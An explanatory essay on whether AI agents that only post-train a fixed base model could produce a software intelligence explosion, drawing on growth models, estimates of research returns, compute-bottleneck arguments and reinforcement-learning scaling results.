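# Could AI agents that improve only post-training drive a software intelligence explosion?

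## What is a post-training loop, and what would make it an explosion?

A post-training loop is a cycle in which AI agents improve a language model by training it further, and the improved model then carries out the next round. Every round starts from the same base model, the network produced by pretraining, which is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The loop is of interest because pretraining is slow. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates that a training run for a leading system takes about three months. It adds that improvements to an already pretrained model could perhaps allow very fast progress without retraining from scratch.

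### From base model to problem solver

In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model gains its broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples.

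Suppose a small base model is given a school maths problem: a teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 59 pencils, so how many are left? The answer is 25, but the model may well not give it. In its training data, one exercise usually follows another, so a likely continuation is a second exercise, such as one about crayons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, gives a similar example, in which a base model follows one quiz question with another, "What is the capital of Italy?", for the same reason.

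The model may still be able to solve the problem. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents do post-training, measured four small base models on GSM8K, a standard set of word problems of this kind. The base models averaged 20.4% correct in the chat format that assistants use, and 45.0% when prompted in plain text with a few worked examples. The developers' own finished versions of these models averaged 87.0%. Changing the prompt, with no training, therefore closed more than a third of the gap between the base and finished models.

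Post-training is every update to the weights after pretraining that shapes the model's behaviour. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. For the pencil problem, a good answer would be "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 59 = 25", with the final number in a fixed place. After training on enough of these examples, the model answers the question it gets.

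A person or a model has to write the demonstrations. When another model writes them, usually a stronger one, the training is called distillation. It can make a small model good with little compute. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Chinese company Alibaba describes building its small Qwen3 models by distillation from its own larger ones.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no demonstrations. The model attempts the problem many times, and a program checks each attempt. If the model produces sixteen rollouts (complete answers) to the pencil problem and four end in 25, the program gives those four a reward of 1 and the other twelve a reward of 0, for an average of 0.25. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each rollout by subtracting that average from its reward. Before rescaling, the correct rollouts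 score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the correct rollouts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The rewards depend only on the final answer, not on whether the model multiplied before subtracting, so training also reinforces faulty reasoning that reaches 25 by luck.

If all sixteen rollouts fail or all sixteen succeed, each one's score equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training. Developers therefore look for problems the model solves only some of the time. For example, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) kept only prompts on which some but not all rollouts succeeded. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or mostly makes it reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

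### One turn of the loop

*Athanor* contains the fullest public record of agents doing this work. Zhou and colleagues gave each of four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a server with eight GPUs. The agents' one-sentence goal was to raise the score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, as high as possible on six tasks, which covered mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, instruction following and multi-step action. No human offered research advice during the 104-hour campaign.

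At the start of each turn of the loop, the agent reads the latest scores and the model's answers to work out what is going wrong. It then picks training data. Within the first hour, each agent had put together its own mixture of roughly 300,000 to 600,000 rows. Next, the agent picks a method and a reward, in this case supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO with rule-based checks. It writes or edits the training code, starts the job, and waits. A GRPO job took a median of 1.6 hours, and a full evaluation took another 26 minutes. An evaluator, which the agents cannot alter, scores the new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). If the score has gone up, the checkpoint becomes a starting point for further work; otherwise, the agent drops it and keeps the note about what failed.

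The agents' reasoning can be quite specific. In one turn from the record, an agent noticed that its fine-tuned model fell into endless repetition under greedy decoding, where the model always emits its most probable next token. The evaluator used greedy decoding on five of the six tasks. GRPO had not fixed the problem because it trained on randomly sampled answers, which rarely loop. The agent rewrote the training program so that each rollout had a one-in-four chance of using greedy decoding, and it rebuilt the set of training problems. Its next checkpoint scored 57.3 on the suite, up from 49.7, and the agent shared the change with its teammates.

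The handover to the improved model is missing. Claude Opus 5.5 did the research at the start and was still doing it at the end; the Qwen model that it trained never ran an experiment. Write B for the base model and Mₖ for the model at the end of round k. A closed loop then has the form

Mₖ₊₁ = Train(B, recipe chosen by Mₖ)

where Train may begin from B itself or from a checkpoint that descends from it. In *Athanor* the recipe always comes from the same outside model. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) makes the handover part of its definition of recursive self-improvement: a system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system for the next improvement. Some work goes directly at the missing step. *RSI-Prime* (2026), for instance, trains models on records of model-training work so that they become better at training other models.

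### What the loop may change

Inside the loop, agents may change the training data, the rewards, the training algorithm and the tools around the model, such as its prompts, its memory and the software that lets it run code. They may not start a new pretraining run, change the architecture (the layout of the network) or switch to a different base model. Rank and colleagues impose a similar condition in their benchmark, where agents may fine-tune only the base model they receive.

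This is much narrower than AI software as a whole. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts architectures and the methods of the original training run as software, along with fine-tuning, prompting and tools. An agent in a post-training loop might well discover a better way to pretrain, but it could not use the discovery.

Mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, is hard to classify. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and says the stage uses less data than pretraining but more than post-training. The method resembles pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) explains that the model still learns to predict the next token, but on more selective data with more mathematics, code and instructions. *OctoThinker* (2025) even allows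 for changes to the architecture at this stage. Yet practitioners often count mid-training as part of post-training. For example, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, lists it among post-training techniques.

Scale is the better guide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100 to 500 billion tokens as typical for mid-training. The largest first mixtures in *Athanor* held about 600,000 rows, which would be 6 billion tokens even at 10,000 tokens a row.

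The classification matters because mid-training changes what later reinforcement learning can achieve. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* cites the *OctoThinker* experiments, in which the same GRPO recipe produced strong gains on Qwen models but failed on Llama models, and attributes the difference to the reasoning-heavy text in Qwen's mid-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a more controlled comparison, found a smaller effect. It ran identical reinforcement learning from two checkpoints, one with mid-training and one without, and over 20 updates the mid-trained one earned 4.3% more reward with answers 12% shorter. If a loop may train on hundreds of billions of new tokens, it can change the base model it starts from, and its results then no longer show what one fixed base model can support. The strict reading excludes large-scale further pretraining but allows modest fine-tuning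 on new text.

A stronger outside teacher also breaks the condition. If a large model writes the solutions to the pencil problems and the small model copies them, part of the gain comes from the large model's pretraining. The student's progress then partly reflects how far it was behind the teacher, and a loop at the frontier has no stronger teacher to copy. *Cura 1T* (2026), a healthcare model whose developers describe its training as recursive self-improvement, doesn't meet the condition because a frontier model supplies corrected explanations wherever the trained model's reasoning fails.

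A post-training loop can include self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own best answers or those of an earlier checkpoint from the same base, so nothing comes in from outside.

In practice, it is hard to exclude outside teachers. Zhou and colleagues barred their agents from calling or downloading any other model but let them use public datasets. All four agents built on the same corpus of reasoning traces, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which made up 76 to 87% of the public rows in their first mixtures. Stronger models had produced much of the public data. The campaign is therefore good evidence about the agents' research skill but much weaker evidence about how far a base model could improve by training on its own output.

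### When the loop would count as an explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software and this makes AI progress accelerate, even though the amount of computing hardware stays the same. Forethought contrasts this with a "fizzle", in which AI still improves AI but each doubling of capability takes longer than the one before. A post-training loop would drive an explosion only if it ran unaided, accelerated, and produced large gains in capability, and it could meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

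A loop runs unaided if no person has to choose the experiments or approve the results. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sorts systems by whether a human is in the loop, reviews a signal that the system generates, or is absent. Current systems span this range. In *Cura 1T*, a person approves each round's plan and then decides whether to keep the new model. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), an agent system ran four rounds of post-training on a 30-billion-parameter base model with no human in the loop, and finished within one point of the best human entry on a single benchmark. The paper does not present this result as evidence that recursive self-improvement is close to solved.

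People still direct the research at the companies that build the strongest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. It states "We are not there yet" and says the remaining gap is in choosing goals. Anthropic's later *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic's own figure was 26% of research and development work "led" by its model Claude, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

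A post-training loop that runs without human help could continue for years at a constant or falling pace. It will speed up only if each improved model is better at improving models, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain. A simple growth model expresses this condition as a number.

A loop can accelerate without going far, meaning without producing a large total gain before it stops. For example, each round might close half of the remaining gap between the current model and the best model that the base permits, with the first round taking nine weeks and each later round taking a third as long as the one before. Progress per week would rise every round, but the loop would reach its ceiling within 14 weeks. If that ceiling were low, the result would be only a somewhat better model. People who expect an explosion have a much larger gain in mind. *The software intelligence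 explosion debate needs experiments* describes an explosion as several years of AI progress in a single year, through software alone.

Four things might keep a post-training loop from becoming an explosion. The base model could limit the gains, if Interconnects is right that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour learned in pretraining. Returns could diminish, since researchers, human or artificial, tend to find the easy improvements early. Experiments could run short of compute, since the hardware is assumed not to grow. Finally, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that fast software progress depends on scaling up training compute.

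The last limit is the quality of feedback. A program can check that 25 pencils remain, but it cannot check most of what people want from a model. The survey of recursive self-improvement reports that self-training works for code and mathematics but degrades where answers cannot be checked. Poor feedback can also be mistaken for one of the other limits. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), which runs post-training as a loop with a memory of past failures, warns that scores may plateau because the capability is exhausted, or only because the test is no longer informative.

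## When would such a loop speed up, and when would it fade?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model in their 2025 report for Forethought to show when a self-improving loop speeds up and when it fades. In the model, AI researchers write papers that let AI run on less hardware. At first the hardware runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows.

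If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the work per doubling keeps growing by half while the workforce doubles, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Doublings would all take the same time if the work exactly doubled with each one.

### The growth model

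*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, 2026) expresses the same model using an equation from the economics of innovation.

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. The exponent λ measures how much additional labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

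While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of hardware, better software supplies more labour, and Chan and colleagues assume that E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with kA, where k is a constant, and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as A rises. The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which means that the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. In terms of r:

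next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(λ × (1/r − 1))

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each software doubling takes less time than the last, whereas doublings take longer and longer when r is below 1.

Forethought considers cases where λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next ones take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next ones take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although the loop is fading in this second case, the software still becomes about thirty times better in a bit under a year.

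The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ strongly affects how sharply. Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from three fields of AI, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, limits λ to 1 or less, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the follow-up to the first report, uses a median of only 0.3 for λ, after allowing for duplicated work and a fixed supply of compute for experiments. With λ at 0.3 and r still at 1.4, each doubling takes only 6% less time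 than the last.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research. If labour and software have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software. So r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour.

Forethought does a crude version of this calculation for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm has become about 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees have grown by roughly 7% per year, so r comes out at 4. Forethought puts little weight on the result. Most of its other figures come from the research group Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which uses the number of researchers in a field to measure effort.

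Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these with older estimates and adds one based on how much less compute a model needs to do the same task. On a logarithmic scale, this efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86, which puts r at 1.07.

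| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Tadepalli |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 | – | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
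| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Forethought |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | – | Forethought |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes a fade. Forethought's first report adjusts figures like these to reach a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole, because the figures leave out new capabilities and most gains made after pretraining. It then lowers that guess to 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while hardware was growing and an explosion would have to happen without that growth. The value would be near the lower end if progress needs large experiments, and near the higher end if methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools, can produce large gains.

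### Problems with the data

Research effort is hard to measure. As Chan and colleagues explain, Ho and Whitfill count the distinct authors who have published in a field. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field borrows. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which came from computer vision. Missing these people doesn't affect the estimate of r if their numbers grow at the same rate as those of the people counted. If their numbers grow more slowly, true research effort has grown more slowly than the count, and r is higher than the estimate.

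The rate of software progress is even less certain. In its essay on the sources of software progress, Epoch AI notes that several estimates of r assume the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and it expects the correction to raise r severalfold. The correction would probably only about double r, since a tenfold fall is 3.3 halvings and a threefold fall is 1.6.

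But Epoch AI also doubts that researchers' ideas caused most of this progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, the second should have been about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't differ nearly that much in efficiency. Better training data, including synthetic data and distillation from larger models, probably explains a large part of the gap. One early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute.

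Scale may explain much of the rest. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 operations of training compute. With thirty times more compute, it was 26 times as efficient as the LSTM. A single invention can therefore look like years of steady software progress because companies keep training larger models. Those experiments were tiny by today's standards, and Epoch AI is wary of extrapolating from them. But if the pattern holds, the historical estimates count some gains from hardware as gains from research, and r would be lower once hardware stopped growing. Epoch AI concluded that an explosion was less likely than it had thought, but still possible.

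This objection applies especially strongly to a post-training loop. The pretraining compute behind its base model never grows, so the loop gains nothing from pretraining methods whose benefits come at larger scale. Whether the loop would also run short of compute for experiments is a separate dispute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gets opposite answers from two versions of one economic model.

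The equation may fail in this setting. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested it where growth is a few percent a year. Growth in an explosion would be many times faster. The equation also implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress at once, but some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

### A loop with a ceiling

The basic equation also has no upper limit, so with r above 1, software quality goes to infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. More plausibly, quality would follow the curve for a while and then flatten as it neared some limit. For AI software as a whole, that limit could be too far away to matter much in the early stages, but for a single base model it could be close.

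The following example is illustrative. Suppose that a base model has headroom for three doublings: post-training can make it worth eight times as much to research as it is at the start, and no more. Suppose also that each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, as it would with r = 1.25 and λ = 1. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the second takes 0.87 and the third 0.76. The loop reaches its limit after about 2.6 units. Other values of r change the schedule but not where it ends:

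| r (with λ = 1) | Each doubling time, relative to the last | Time for three doublings | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.2 | 8× |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 8× |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 8× |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.0 | 8× |

Even if improvements never got harder to find before the limit, three doublings would still take 1.75 units, and the gain would be eightfold because its size in this example depends on the headroom, while r determines how fast it arrives.

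An eightfold gain is small compared with what people mean by an explosion. Forethought's follow-up counts software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. It assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and supplied half of all AI progress, with compute supplying the other half. At that rate, an eightfold gain, or three doublings, equals nine months of ordinary software progress. Matching three years of overall AI progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. A base model with less headroom than that could not support even a three-year jump, whatever the value of r.

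The follow-up does include a ceiling, though for AI software in general. Forethought lowers r by a fixed amount with every doubling until r reaches zero at the ceiling, where further research achieves nothing. It places the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first AI that can do all AI research. To estimate this range, it first guesses that training this AI would take 100 to a million times more computation than a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. It then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning, such as better study material and learning rules that biology can't use. Forethought calls the distance to the ceiling a massive uncertainty.

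Forethought gives about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Compressing thirty years into one would require about thirty orders of magnitude of improvement, or a new paradigm that makes that measure irrelevant.

A post-training loop can't use most of the improvements on Forethought's list, because they are ways of learning more from a given amount of training. A developer has to train a new base model to benefit from them fully. The room to improve an existing base model can't exceed the room to improve AI software as a whole, and it is probably much smaller.

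Small headroom may also prevent acceleration in the first place. If r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, as Forethought assumes, a loop that starts at r = 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, counted in doublings. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude away, that still allows a long period of acceleration. If the ceiling is only three doublings away, even a loop that starts at r = 1.25 would drop below 1 before it finished the first doubling. The steady fall is a guess, and Forethought allows that it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until very near the limit, as in the table, or collapse far short of it.

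### Does r carry over to post-training alone?

Every estimate in the literature mixes post-training with other software research or leaves it out. Forethought's follow-up comes closest to separating the two, in the adjustments that lead to its median r of 1.2. It starts from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and doubles it to 2.8, because training efficiency also improves capabilities. It then multiplies by 1.45 for enhancements after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, prompting and tools, which gives about 4. It lowers the figure to 3 for slower growth in experiment compute, to 1.7 for a fixed scale of hardware, and to 1.2 for the easy gains that people will already have made by 2030.

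The factor of 1.45 allows a rough calculation that Forethought doesn't attempt. Suppose overall software quality is the quality of pretraining multiplied by the gain from post-training, and research effort on both has grown at the same rate. The doublings of the two factors then add up to the doublings of overall quality, so the overall r is the sum of their separate r values. Post-training contributes 1.2 of the 4, or 30%. Its r falls to about 0.4 if the later cuts apply to it in full, and stays at 1.2 if none of them apply. Some probably apply only in part, since Forethought thinks experiments are much less of a bottleneck for post-training.

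On these numbers, a loop confined to post-training is more likely to fade than to accelerate, even if r for AI software as a whole is above 1. However, the numbers depend on a single guessed factor. Forethought also warns that post-training may have strongly diminishing returns when the base model stays the same.

There is hardly any direct evidence. Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. Its essay lists an estimate that individual post-training innovations usually improve performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and another that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. These estimates give the size of single steps, but r depends on how often such steps occur and how much more research each one takes than the last. The only yearly rate on the list is Anthropic's informal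 figure of threefold, for which the company gave no reasoning.

There is also a case for a higher r, because many gains in post-training come from better data and better practice tasks, and such progress may depend less on scaling up training. Epoch AI suggests that AI researchers could perhaps sustain an explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and automatic scoring from which a model learns), though it doesn't know how far this could go. Chan and colleagues are similarly unsure how far developers can get by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining.

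Recent speed-ups at AI companies don't show whether the loop would speed up or fade. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That figure covers the whole company, including its work on new base models. A faster pace is also possible with r below 1, because adding a large amount of AI labour to research makes progress jump whatever r is. The value of r determines whether the pace then keeps rising.

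In Tadepalli's model, an explosion faces a further difficulty because it needs returns above 1 on two parts of software quality. These are capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. Improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks, while improving efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks that only humans can do. The central estimate of returns is 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both are above 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Returns to efficiency are the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

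A fixed base model is also likely to limit efficiency gains. The network stays the same size, so producing each token takes about the same compute in every round. The loop can still train the model to reach an answer in fewer tokens, fail less often or do better work with the same compute, and Tadepalli counts all of these as efficiency. But Tadepalli's main measure is the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score with openly available models, and much of that fall presumably came from newer and smaller base models. A post-training loop would have to match the historical rate of decline without them.

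In exchange, each cycle of the feedback loop takes less time. Ord argues that this generation time limits how explosive growth can be, and that software quality can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Training jobs in the *Athanor* campaign took only hours, but the model was small. Post-training a leading model takes longer, and Forethought's first report notes that this stage has been growing.

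Skipping pretraining shortens each turn of the loop, but that may help less than it seems. In one variant of its model, Forethought assumed that developers had to train each new generation from scratch and use some of their software gains to shorten those training runs. The estimated chance of making at least three years of progress in one year was 57% with this requirement and 56% without it. If that is right, a loop that skips pretraining avoids a fairly minor delay but gives up every gain that needs a new base model.

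## Are post-training experiments cheap enough to avoid a compute limit?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use hardware. A post-training loop can multiply its AI researchers by making them more efficient, but it doesn't add chips. Suppose a company can run ten large experiments a week. With a hundred times more AI researchers, it would choose those ten better and stop the bad ones sooner, but beyond some point more thinking would only produce more ideas waiting to be tested. The growth model above doesn't include this limit, because labour is its only research input. If thinking can't replace experiments, a loop could have high returns to research and still stall.

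### Can thinking replace experiments?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets out the objection with a formula that economists use for production, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is cognitive labour. The weight α, which Davidson sets at one half, determines the relative importance of compute and labour. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other, with ρ = 1 meaning they are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), so more labour always speeds up progress, but with compute fixed and α at one half, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds it up only tenfold.

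When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, Y approaches α^(1/ρ) and never passes it. For ρ = −0.2 this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast as today. The formula gives these speed-ups:

| ρ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 100,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
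| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Davidson quotes, cited a study that puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ is about −0.4, which would cap progress at about six times today's pace. Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Since ideas also get harder to find, progress would slow again once it came near the cap.

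Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. Economists usually measured them where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measured the effect of adding workers, rather than of making workers smarter or faster. Estimates of ρ rise towards 0 over longer periods, as firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise research within weeks. Davidson also finds a ceiling below ten implausible, but this judgement rests on reasoning and conversations with AI researchers rather than measurement, and a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

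Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, the exact value makes little difference when labour has increased tenfold, but the table shows a threefold difference at a thousandfold, which Forethought still counts as early in an explosion. Overall, Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

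Much of the dispute is about how large an experiment must be to be informative. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability, so the supposedly fixed supply of experiments grows. But if only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, efficiency doesn't help, because the largest runs grow as efficiency improves. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

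Whitfill and Wu tried both versions on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. With compute as the input, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, and any value of 1 or more means there is no ceiling. With the number of frontier-sized experiments as the input, they estimated −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. Four companies are a small sample, and much of the spending data is guesswork.

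The formula treats progress as limited by its scarcest input. One of Davidson's replies is that there may be several routes to better AI, and researchers would move to whichever one is least limited by compute. Post-training is an obvious candidate if its experiments need little compute.

### What does a post-training run cost?

A post-training experiment starts from an existing model, and researchers can keep it short or run it on a small model. In tests of *CERO* (2026), a method for deciding how many rollouts to spend on each problem, a complete reinforcement learning run on Qwen3-4B-Base took about 36 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, according to figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Ignoring differences between chips, that is enough compute for more than 70,000 of the small runs.

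Full-size post-training used to take little compute too. In 2023, Davidson and several colleagues estimated that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training run. DeepSeek-V3 still fitted that pattern at the end of 2024, when post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%.

Reinforcement learning soon changed this. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It adds that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this stage in o3 as in o1, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pretraining.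 Cursor, a maker of coding tools, has since used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the agency Digital Applied.

Companies could multiply post-training spending quickly because it started from almost nothing. Once it is a large share of the budget, tripling it nearly triples the total. In an article on GPT-5, Epoch AI judged that such growth probably couldn't last much more than a year.

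According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. This suggests that a post-training loop could make substantial progress without a new base model. But OpenAI was rapidly increasing its compute for reinforcement learning at the time, and a loop on fixed hardware could do that only by taking chips from other work.

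AI companies may have a lot of compute they could move to post-training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of the spending at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that stopped pretraining could use all of this hardware for post-training, but this would be a one-time increase in K.

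### How far does more reinforcement learning go?

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out what larger runs achieve. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems that they had held back. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of correct answers after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the plateau, the share the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

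For example, suppose a model starts at 20% and plateaus at 60%, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 46.7% after 10,000, 52% after 20,000 and 55.6% after 40,000. The last doubling uses as much compute as all the earlier training and adds 3.6 percentage points.

Real runs followed such curves closely. A curve the team fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its largest run predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

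A loop needs research that raises the plateau, because reaching the same plateau sooner soon stops helping. Khatri and colleagues found several choices that raised it. Two newer loss functions (formulas for turning rewards into weight updates) did much better than the popular DAPO method. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the plateau from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, although they slowed early progress. Model size had the largest effect. A much bigger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning.

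Other choices mostly changed the speed. These included how the training averages losses and rescales rewards, and whether the chips keep generating answers while the model updates. The team also lists the choice of training problems among these, but dropping problems that the model already solved 90% of the time raised the plateau in one test. When the team reversed one choice at a time in its best recipe, ScaleRL, most versions reached nearly the same plateau and differed mainly in speed.

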